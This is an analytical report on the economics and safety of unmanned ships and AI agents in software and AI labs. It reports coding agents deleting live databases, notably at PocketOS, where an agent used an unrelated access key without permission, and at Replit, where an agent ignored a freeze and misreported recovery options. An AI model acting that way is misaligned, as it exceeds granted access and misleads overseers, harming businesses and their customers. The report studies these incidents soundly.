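| No fuel savings | $1.1 million cheaper | $0.5 million cheaper |
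| With fuel savings | $7.0 million cheaper | $4.3 million cheaper |
| With fuel savings, but only the unmanned ship burns diesel | $29.7 million dearer | $19.2 million dearer |
| With fuel savings, and both ships burn diesel | $8.5 million cheaper | Not reported |

Fuel matters more than navigation. Most large ships burn heavy fuel oil, which is so thick and dirty that the ship has to heat and purify it first. Matthews (2017), in *Unmanned ships are coming*, explains that automating this process would be impractical, so an unmanned ship would probably need a cleaner, more expensive fuel. The cost of carrying freight would then rise by as much as 14.8 percent instead of falling by 3.4 percent. In the 2015 report, diesel costs 64 percent more than heavy fuel oil, and the unmanned ship breaks even only if that premium falls to about 12 percent. Unmanned ships would lose this disadvantage if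 environmental rules made every ship burn diesel.

The literature review also lists costs that such studies leave out, including insurance, cyber security and sending people to a disabled ship. Even a small increase in accidents could cancel the smaller gains. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a gain of $0.5 million over 25 years is worth about $47,000 a year. An unmanned ship worth $34 million would lose all of that if its yearly chance of sinking rose by 0.14 percentage points, or about one extra loss in 700 years of sailing. Canceling the gain of $4.3 million would take about one extra loss in 84 years.

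### Short voyages and expensive crews

A ship on a short route avoids some of these problems. The container ship that Kooij and colleagues studied spends three days at sea, then three in port, so mechanics can reach its engines often. They found that removing the whole crew would save money if three diesel generators replaced the single main engine, because the ship could still reach safety if one generator failed. With hydrogen fuel cells, which need less attention, the unmanned ship would cost €1.4 million to €7.4 million more a year than the crewed one.

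Some intermediate steps save little. Once the ship can navigate near shore, the owner no longer needs a captain aboard and saves €216,000 a year. The navigation system and shore control centre that replace the captain cost between €138,000 and €231,000, even when 30 ships share the centre. Someone must also watch the ship and its cargo in port, which costs at least €253,000 a year if the company hires an agent on a chief officer's pay.

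Wages matter more than the price of the new equipment. In the study's most favourable estimates, every step short of fuel cells would be profitable even if the new systems cost more than four times as much as assumed. But these estimates use Dutch crew costs, and an Algerian crew on an Algerian ship costs less than a fifth as much. At that price, none of the steps would be profitable. Shipowners can hire from low-wage countries and register their ships abroad, which mines in the Pilbara largely can't do. The case for unmanned ships is therefore strongest on short European routes with well-paid crews.

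Other studies of short routes reach similar conclusions. *A framework for the economic environmental feasibility assessment of short sea shipping* (Dantas and Theotokatos, 2023) cites research by Santos and Guedes Soares on a small container ship off Portugal. The autonomous version earned about the same return as a conventional ship even though it cost 32 percent more to buy. Akbar and others modelled a crewed ship from Rotterdam that passes containers to small autonomous ships along the Norwegian coast. According to the literature review, this arrangement cut operating costs by about 11 percent, almost entirely by removing crews.

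### Yara Birkeland

The container ship Yara Birkeland still has a crew, although the conditions for removing it are unusually good. The 80-metre ship carries fertiliser from a factory in Norway to a deep-sea port 11 nautical miles away and never sails far from help. It runs on batteries, so there is no diesel engine to maintain. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, also controls the cargo and the factory quay.

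Kongsberg, the Norwegian company that supplies the ship's technology, announced the project in 2017. The ship was to start work in late 2018 with people aboard and become fully autonomous by 2020. Maritime Business World records that the partners moved the date for full autonomy to 2022, then paused the project in 2020. The ship entered service in the spring of 2022, and Kongsberg expected two years of testing before certification.

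Yara reports that the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023. Two years after its christening, it could leave the quay, cross to the port and dock by itself while a navigator watched. People still had to moor it because its robotic mooring arms were being tested. By then Yara expected the trial to last until early 2026. Knut Midtsian, the project's interface manager, said the delay arose because the technology took longer than expected to make reliable and there were no regulations for such a ship.

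The short route also makes navigation harder. The News International's *First electric autonomous cargo ship launched in Norway* describes a narrow fjord with two bridges, strong currents, merchant ships, pleasure boats and kayaks. On an ocean crossing, navigation is easy for most of the voyage, but no mechanic is within reach.

Kongsberg reports that Yara Birkeland's crew has fallen from five to three, with a further cut to two planned. By June 2026, Yara Birkeland and two electric cargo ships owned by the Norwegian grocery group ASKO were sailing without a chief engineer aboard, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. One engineer at a control centre looked after all three. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute that works on the technology, says the next goal is to move the navigator ashore, followed by the captain.

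The engineer was the first crew member to leave these ships, although Kooij and colleagues expected engineers to leave last. The difference arises because these ships use batteries and electric motors. Much of a chief engineer's job on an electric ship is monitoring automated systems, which someone can do from land.

Moving the job ashore may not save much labour, however. Kooij and colleagues assume that filling a post around the clock takes 5.7 employees on shore but only two on a ship, because two crews alternate. One shore post supervising three ships would therefore need nearly as many engineers as the six aboard. With six ships, it would save about half the staff. A fleet that sails only at certain hours could operate with fewer staff ashore, but the owner would still need several ships before remote supervision saved much labour.

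By the time of the pause, Yara Birkeland had cost about €30 million, roughly five times as much as a conventional ship its size, though Kooij and colleagues attribute much of the difference to its batteries. Yara acknowledges that the investment will take a very long time to pay back, but says it saves money on every container it ships. Those savings don't depend on removing the crew, because Yara's figures work out at about 125 containers per voyage with only three people aboard, while a truck with one driver carries one or two.

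### Autonomous navigation in Japan

Japan has ships that navigate by themselves. The Nippon Foundation, a large charity, started a programme for such ships in 2020 to relieve crew shortages and reduce accidents caused by human error, according to its *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). By March 2026, all four ships in the programme's latest stage had passed government inspection. One is the Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry that carries up to 500 passengers between the mainland and the island of Shodoshima.

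Genbu, a 135-metre container ship built for autonomous navigation, began regular service between Kobe and Tokyo, with stops on the way, on 30 January 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes its navigation as equivalent to Level 4. A Level 4 road vehicle needs no driver within its operating domain. The Nippon Foundation uses the term for ships that can navigate on their own within set limits, such as a particular route.

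Level 4 automation has different economic effects at sea than on the road. It can remove the only person in a truck, but navigation is just one of the ten groups of tasks that Kooij and colleagues identified on a ship. MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that the Japanese classification society ClassNK certified Genbu as a ship with an approved autonomous navigation system, but a ship with such a system can still have a full crew.

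The ferry Olympia Dream Seto has a crew. Its operator planned to make full use of autonomous navigation once the crew knew the system better, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. Even if the ferry can always steer itself, passengers will need people to organise an evacuation. For now, autonomous navigation may reduce accidents or make the crew's work easier without saving much on wages.

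### Survey vessels and naval drones

Small vessels have operated without crews sooner because they often carry only instruments or weapons. Reach Remote 1, an uncrewed 24-metre vessel, maps and inspects the seabed, a job that usually takes a much larger ship. SINTEF says it cuts emissions by 90 percent and crew requirements by 75 percent. A survey ship is large partly because it must house the people who work on it, so it can be smaller without them, but a freighter still needs room for its cargo.

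Operators on land can control Reach Remote 1, so the absence of a crew does not show how much the vessel does by itself. Genbu has advanced navigation, but there is no evidence that it sails without a crew. A count of uncrewed vessels would therefore differ from a count of autonomous ones.

Navies also want to remove crews so that they can send boats into places too dangerous for sailors. If a drone boat is destroyed, the navy loses money, but no one aboard dies. Navies also don't need to show that the boat carries freight more cheaply than a conventional ship. The Independent's *The US Navy is spending millions on testing new drone technology* reports that an American spending law set aside nearly $5 billion for autonomous systems at sea.

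### The international code

International crewing rules were written for ships with a captain aboard. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is voluntary. The agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

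The later date could slip. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, gives 2032 as the earliest possible date and notes that the IMO may have to revisit the timetable. Meanwhile, countries will collect operating experience under the voluntary code, though the IMO can adopt the mandatory version before they finish.

Under the code, a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times. The master may be ashore but must be able to intervene. A ship needs a risk assessment before approval, and the country where it is registered must certify any control centre that operates it. The code also applies when only one function is autonomous or remotely controlled and a crew does everything else, so it suits the gradual approach in Norway.

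The code may still require more people than shipowners hope. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, found that an advanced draft defined autonomous ships as able to work without human intervention but also required human oversight and kept rules on minimum safe crewing. Friedman therefore questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Owners will save little by moving captains ashore if each ship still needs its own captain.

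The code does not cover passenger ships, so Olympia Dream Seto operates under Japan's national rules. The code also exempts warships, which lets navies test and use drone boats without meeting its standard for cargo ships.

### Drone boat collisions and fires at sea

The clearest recent accidents involved naval boats. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a drone boat stalled. Reuters reported that while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. The published accounts do not establish why the second boat failed to avoid the first.

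A few weeks earlier, in another Navy test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone when somebody accidentally sent a command that started the drone's engine. The accident threw the boat's captain into the water. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes both accidents to software faults. That explanation is incomplete for the towing accident, because somebody sent the command by mistake. The towing accident resembles the near misses in Australian mines, where people were close to a stopped machine that could start again.

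There is much less evidence about autonomous merchant ships. Yara mentions no collision in its account of Yara Birkeland's first 175 voyages. Even if none occurred, the calculation used for Aurora's trucks would rule out only a collision rate above about one in 58 voyages. People were also aboard to prevent accidents, so the record is weak evidence of how the ship would perform without them.

Matthews describes a 2017 study of 100 shipping accidents between 1999 and 2015. It found that collisions and groundings might have been much less likely without a crew, but the damage from any accident could have been greater because nobody would have been aboard to limit it. Fires are the clearest example, because an unmanned ship has no one to put out a fire that the automatic systems fail to control, although it also puts no seafarers at risk.

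## AI agents in software work

Software was the first large niche for AI agents. A coding agent reads a program's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, often over many steps. Programmers already do this work on computers with tools that accept typed commands, so an agent needs no new physical infrastructure. Most of its mistakes do little harm, since a programmer can test a change before anyone depends on it and can restore the previous version. But some agents can also reach the live servers and databases that customers are using, and several have deleted them.

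### Software's share of agent activity

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is one of the largest studies of what agents do. It uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers who connect their own programs to Claude through its API (application programming interface). A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. The second is a set of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the first set. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

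The sample counts actions rather than jobs, which inflates software's share because coding takes many steps. If a coding job took ten times as many actions as any other job, coding would account for half of the actions but about 9 percent of the jobs. Counting actions is arguably better for estimating risk, though, because each action is a chance to make a mistake. The study also covers only one company's customers, and Claude itself sorted the actions into categories. Anthropic could not always tell whether an agent was doing real work or being tested.

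*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) measured the tools available to agents rather than the agents' actions. Merlin Stein, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools come in packages called MCP servers, which connect agents to services such as calendars, databases and web browsers through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Software and other IT work accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads.

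Stein also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Some only read information, some help with analysis, and "action" tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The share of use that went to action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months, mostly because developers downloaded more tools for controlling browsers and whole computers.

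Stein measured use by downloads and could match them to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Somebody can download a package without an agent ever using it. The calculation also assumes that each installation uses every tool in the package once, so a package with nine action tools and one reading tool counts as 90 percent action even if the agent only reads. The trend towards action is therefore better established than the exact percentages.

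The download figures probably also overstate software's share, since developers are the most likely to install packages this way. Software's share was 80 percent on Smithery, a site that also counts the use of tools on remote servers. Stein's comparison with other platforms gives a wider range.

| Platform or group | Measure | Share in software or computing |
|---|---|---|
| Public agent tools | Downloads | 90% |
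| Smithery | Uses of tools | 80% |
| OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models | Text processed | 58% |
| Claude API | Usage | 52% |
| Comet, a web-browsing agent | Queries | 30% |
| World workforce | Workers | 2% |

These figures are based on different categories and months, and some include chatbots as well as agents. But even the lowest platform figure is about 15 times computing's share of the workforce, so the conclusion that software came first does not depend on either study's method.

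Newer data show coding agents spreading further. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects that showed signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. These figures measure growth within software, so they don't show whether software's share of all agent work has changed since the February study.

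### Approving each step, or watching

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. If a programmer approves every step, the employer still pays for the programmer's attention, much as it would for a person who must stay ready to drive at Level 3. Letting the agent run without approval saves more labour.

Anthropic found that users let agents run with full automatic approval more often as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stop.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each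 action to watching and stepping in.

Users may prevent some mistakes by interrupting an agent, but not every interruption does this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 percent came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. Interrupting also helps only if the user notices the problem in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and a single command can delete a database faster than that.

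People were also less often involved in harder work, taking part in 87 percent of API calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for complex ones. Overall, 73 percent of calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. The true share with human involvement is probably lower, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none.

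Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. But in a job of 100 actions, each with an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55 percent. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many coding jobs would contain none. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, since users generally want their emails sent.

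### Pay, repositories and tests

All three factors in the adoption condition favour software. Programmers are well paid, so each hour an agent saves is worth a lot. As an example with invented figures, suppose a job takes a programmer four hours, and reviewing an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the reviewer rejects half of the attempts and does those jobs by hand, the rework takes an average of two hours per job, and the agent saves an average of 1.5 hours. If each attempt costs $40 in computing, the agent saves $110 per job when an hour of labour costs $100, but loses $2.50 when it costs $25. Because computing costs the same in both cases, agents save money first where labour is expensive.

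The infrastructure was also largely in place, because software teams keep their code in central repositories that an agent can search for the information it needs. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with planning how to sell to an important customer, where much of the necessary knowledge is in sales staff's heads. A company that wants an agent to do that work may first have to collect and write down what its employees know, which is a fixed cost.

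Coding agents can also build infrastructure for other agents, such as MCP servers, which connect agents to other services. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of the new MCP servers published in January 2025 and 62 percent of those published in February 2026. Driverless trucks, by contrast, don't build the infrastructure needed to automate the next mine. If connections to other services keep getting easier to build, missing interfaces will delay agents in other kinds of office work less than they would have a few years ago.

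The clearest advantage of software work for AI agents may be that changes are easy to test and undo. A programmer can run new code and see whether it works, and automatic tests can check hundreds of cases within minutes. Version control records each change to the files, so the programmer can restore an earlier version if the new one fails. Anthropic cautions that trust in agents may grow more slowly in law, medicine and finance, where checking the output can take as much expertise as producing it.

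Code that passes its tests still needs a reviewer. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent coding test. Code can produce the right answer and still be hard to maintain or rest on a wrong assumption about the rest of the system. In a July 2025 survey, nearly 30 percent of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time they had saved, compared with 17 percent of junior developers. Nolan suggests that juniors may feel more productive partly because they do not yet see the problems they are adding.

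These surveys and tests involved older models, and better models should need fewer corrections. But better output also gives people less reason to check it. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues relied on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. Supervision then appears to take less effort, but more errors get through.

### Why costlier tasks are used more

Appel and colleagues found that API customers used Claude more often for tasks that cost more, which seems to contradict an explanation based on cost. They studied one million exchanges between Claude and these customers' programs in August 2025. The customers pay for each token, a piece of text that the model reads or writes, so some tasks cost much more than others. Computing tasks cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but were far more common. Across the sample, a task that cost 1 percent more was about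 3 percent more common. At that rate, a task costing 50 percent more would be about 3.4 times as common (1.5 cubed).

The pattern reversed when Appel and colleagues controlled for the type of occupation and for how people worked with Claude on each task. A 1 percent higher cost was then associated with 0.29 percent less use, so a task costing 50 percent more would be about 11 percent less common. They describe this analysis as preliminary and conclude that the models' abilities and the value of automating a task matter more than its cost.

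This counts against the idea that firms automate the cheapest tasks first, but not against the adoption condition, which compares cost with savings. For example, a firm gains more from automating a task that costs $3 in computing and saves $60 of labour than one that costs $1 and saves $10. In the study, "cost" means only what the customer pays Anthropic. It excludes the time people spend checking the output and the wages the customer saves.

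Later evidence suggests that costlier tasks do tend to be more valuable. Anthropic (2026) matched work conversations in its chat and office products to occupations, and found that conversations in the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens as those in the worst-paid third. The relationship is loose, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. The 2025 study also used data from different products. Neither study tests the relationship directly by comparing computing costs, review time and wages saved for the same tasks.

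### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

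The agent needed an access key to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also gave access to everything else in the Railway account. The agent deleted the volume with one command to Railway's API, which did not require confirmation. The volume held live data, and deleting it also deleted its backups.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

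Railway recovered PocketOS's deleted database, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the restoration was apparently complete. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, still describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. In Crane's account, 30 hours is roughly the time between the deletion and his writing about it, and by then the rental companies were working again with incomplete records.

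Crane and Railway disagree about two of the causes. Crane says that all of Railway's keys gave full access. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that customers could already create keys for a single project, but admits that the process did not make this choice clear. Crane also says that Railway kept backups in the same volume as the data, and quotes a warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable. A copy survived, since the data was recovered, but PocketOS could not reach it without Railway's help.

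They agree on the most important design flaw, which was that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a program that deleted one through the API had no such protection. Railway's staff already knew about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told another customer, who was seeking data from before 13 April, that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

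The agent's written "confession" attracted a lot of attention but is weak evidence about the cause. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A language model can write such an explanation from the record of the session, whether or not the explanation describes what led to the action. The model also quoted a rule as if it covered the deletion, but the rule prohibited destructive commands in Git, a version control program, and did not mention storage at a hosting company. Crane is still right in his broader conclusion that a written instruction cannot reliably stop an agent that has both the key and the command.

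### Replit, DataTalks.Club and Kiro

Three other cases followed a similar course.

| Case | What the agent was working on | What it deleted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application | A live database | The user restored it |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Resolving a technical problem | The environment of a cost-reporting service | Service returned after about 13 hours |
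| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Moving a website and removing duplicates | Live servers, a database and its visible backups | Amazon restored the data after 24 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | A live database and its visible backups | Railway restored the data within about three days |

The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported that it deleted a live database after he had told it to make no more changes, then wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent uses for development from those that serve customers.

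In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course provider DataTalks.Club, describes using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. He used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems from a written description and keeps a file listing everything it has created. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates.

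Grigorev stopped the process and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old files to the new computer, and the agent unpacked them without his noticing. Terraform's list now included the live course platform. The agent then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything on the list, which deleted the platform and two and a half years of students' work. Amazon's support staff found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the database, which had more than 1.9 million rows in one table.

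Grigorev blamed himself for the incident. Claude had advised him to keep the two websites' systems separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw the agent's message that it was about to run the destroy command, and let it continue because the explanation sounded logical. He was watching the agent, as Anthropic recommends, but did not know that the list had changed.

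The cause of the Kiro outage is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had let the company's Kiro coding agent change a system without a second person's approval. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a 13-hour interruption followed.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically an access setting that gave the engineer's role too many permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region and that no customers had contacted it about the outage. The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but the newspaper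 had quoted the company as saying that both incidents were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out, so both contributed. Amazon's defence resembles TuSimple's after its truck crash and has the same weakness. Amazon is right, however, that the case does not show that agents make more such errors than engineers do. Showing that would require knowing how many changes each had made and how many had gone wrong.

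Amazon also disputed reports that AI had caused several outages on its shopping website in March 2026. Nolan cites press accounts of an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone removed the reference. According to Amazon, only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice from an outdated internal page, and none involved code written by AI. If that account is correct, the engineer took the harmful step, so the outage provides little evidence about autonomous operation.

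### Live systems and the limits of undo

If an agent ruins a program's code, a programmer can usually restore an earlier version from version control in seconds. But version control does not normally record the bookings in a customer database or the servers that keep a website running. If an agent can change these, how easily its work can be undone depends on the backups, delays and permissions already in place.

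In the PocketOS case, a deletion made through Railway's website could be reversed for 48 hours, but the same deletion made through its API took effect immediately. Someone classifying the agent's action from the command alone could not know whether a usable backup existed. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 percent has the same weakness, because Claude could judge each action only from the context visible to it. Some actions may therefore be more or less reversible than they appear.

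Customers may also bear much of the harm. PocketOS's customers, the car rental companies, had not chosen to use a coding agent, but they lost access to their bookings for a weekend. PocketOS would bear part of that loss through refunds or cancelled subscriptions, and the rental companies would bear the rest. The adoption condition counts only PocketOS's part as an expected accident cost.

The remedies are fairly simple. A hosting company can delay every deletion, limit each access key to one project and require a person to confirm destructive commands. A customer can keep a backup that the agent can't access. These measures limit the damage even when the agent makes a mistake. Once a hosting company builds its safeguards, they protect all its customers at little extra cost per customer.

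Some remedies give up part of the labour saving. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reviews each plan and runs the commands himself, so agents now assist with his infrastructure work instead of doing it autonomously. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. Delayed deletion takes less labour than either, so it may be easier to keep in place when a team is in a hurry.

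### A vendor's count of agent failures

Cyera, which sells data security products, has tried to count such failures. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases relevant to businesses and concluded that in 188 of them an AI system had caused harm without an attacker.

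The count of 188 is a rough estimate. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but the article doesn't say so. Its chart shows 69 cases of deletion and 10 of financial harm, but its text gives 65 and 19. Some examples fit the description poorly. One is the exposure of Sears customer records through a badly configured database, which is a different kind of failure from an agent taking a harmful action.

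Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that dramatic failures are more likely to become public. They say the damage is usually irreversible, but PocketOS, their opening example, had recovered its data a month before they published.

Deletion was still the largest group of cases with real damage, at 65 of 137. Almost all of these involved a coding agent that could run commands or change a code repository without confirming destructive steps. The four cases described here fit this pattern, but Cyera's collection includes at least two of them, so it is not fully independent evidence.

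Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp increase from December, which they attribute to companies giving agents more freedom. Growth in use could produce the same increase even if agents became more reliable. Stein found that downloads of agent tools rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If harmful actions rose tenfold while all actions rose a hundredfold, the rate of harm would have fallen by 90 percent. Cyera's count does not include the total number of actions, so it cannot show whether coding agents are becoming safer or more dangerous.

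## AI agents inside AI companies

AI developers were among the first companies to give agents serious work. Their engineers and researchers use agents, often running on unreleased models, to write code, run experiments and test new models. This small group of workers shapes the next generation of models. In the summer of 2026, developers and a government institute disclosed that agents had reached real computer systems without permission during tests.

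### Why developers start early

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as deciding what to try. The engineering suits agents for the same reasons as other software work, and the labour costs more, so saving time is worth more. In the earlier invented example, an agent saved an average of 1.5 hours per job and used $40 of computing, a gain of $110 when labour cost $100 an hour. At $500 an hour, or about $1 million a year, the gain would be $710. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so a company may value their time at more than their pay.

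An AI developer runs its own models at cost, while customers pay a retail price. Internal use still has an opportunity cost, because a chip running an agent can't serve a customer or train a model at the same time. But the developer already has the chips, tools and code repositories, so it has few additional fixed costs.

Many results in AI research are also easy to measure. An agent can change how a small model is trained, see whether the model's test score rises, and try again. It is harder to check whether a research question was worth asking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's success rate rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Testing only difficult points may have favoured Claude,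 since researchers are more likely to choose badly there.

Staff at AI companies get new models before customers do. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and described them as some of the earliest adopters of AI.

### Code, research and the pace of progress

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. These figures are weak evidence of how much faster research goes, because engineers still direct and review the work, and some of the code is for programs that nobody would have bothered to write when coding took more effort.

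Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic got these figures by having its own models rate the work, and the ratings could be wrong in either direction. A model might miss planning that people did in conversation, or see human involvement where there was none, as Claude sometimes did in Anthropic's study of agent actions. If the method stayed the same, the increase is more convincing than the exact level.

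Comparable figures from other developers are older and cover only code. Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and in April 2025 that the share was well over 30 percent. That same month, Microsoft's chief executive estimated that AI had written 20 to 30 percent of the code in some of the company's projects. Coding agents have improved so much since then that these figures can't show how the companies compare today.

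Staff surveys don't reliably measure how much AI speeds up work. In a 2025 trial by METR, which evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have changed greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and also criticised the sample size and framing of the report's staff survey.

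Even an accurate measure of productivity wouldn't give the pace of research, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run. In a simple model, making researchers m times as productive with the same computing makes progress m^a times as fast, where a is between 0 and 1. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour would have to speed up about fivefold to double the pace of progress, which would make a about 0.43. Anthropic's estimate implied that doubling the pace would take a fortyfold speedup, which would make a about 0.19. A fourfold gain in productivity would therefore make progress about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

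The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times.

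The public version of the assessment centres on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which is a large effect but far smaller than the 45-fold increase in code.

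The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. In August, the company said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

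By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether the true figure is above or below two.

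### Whether AI research comes first

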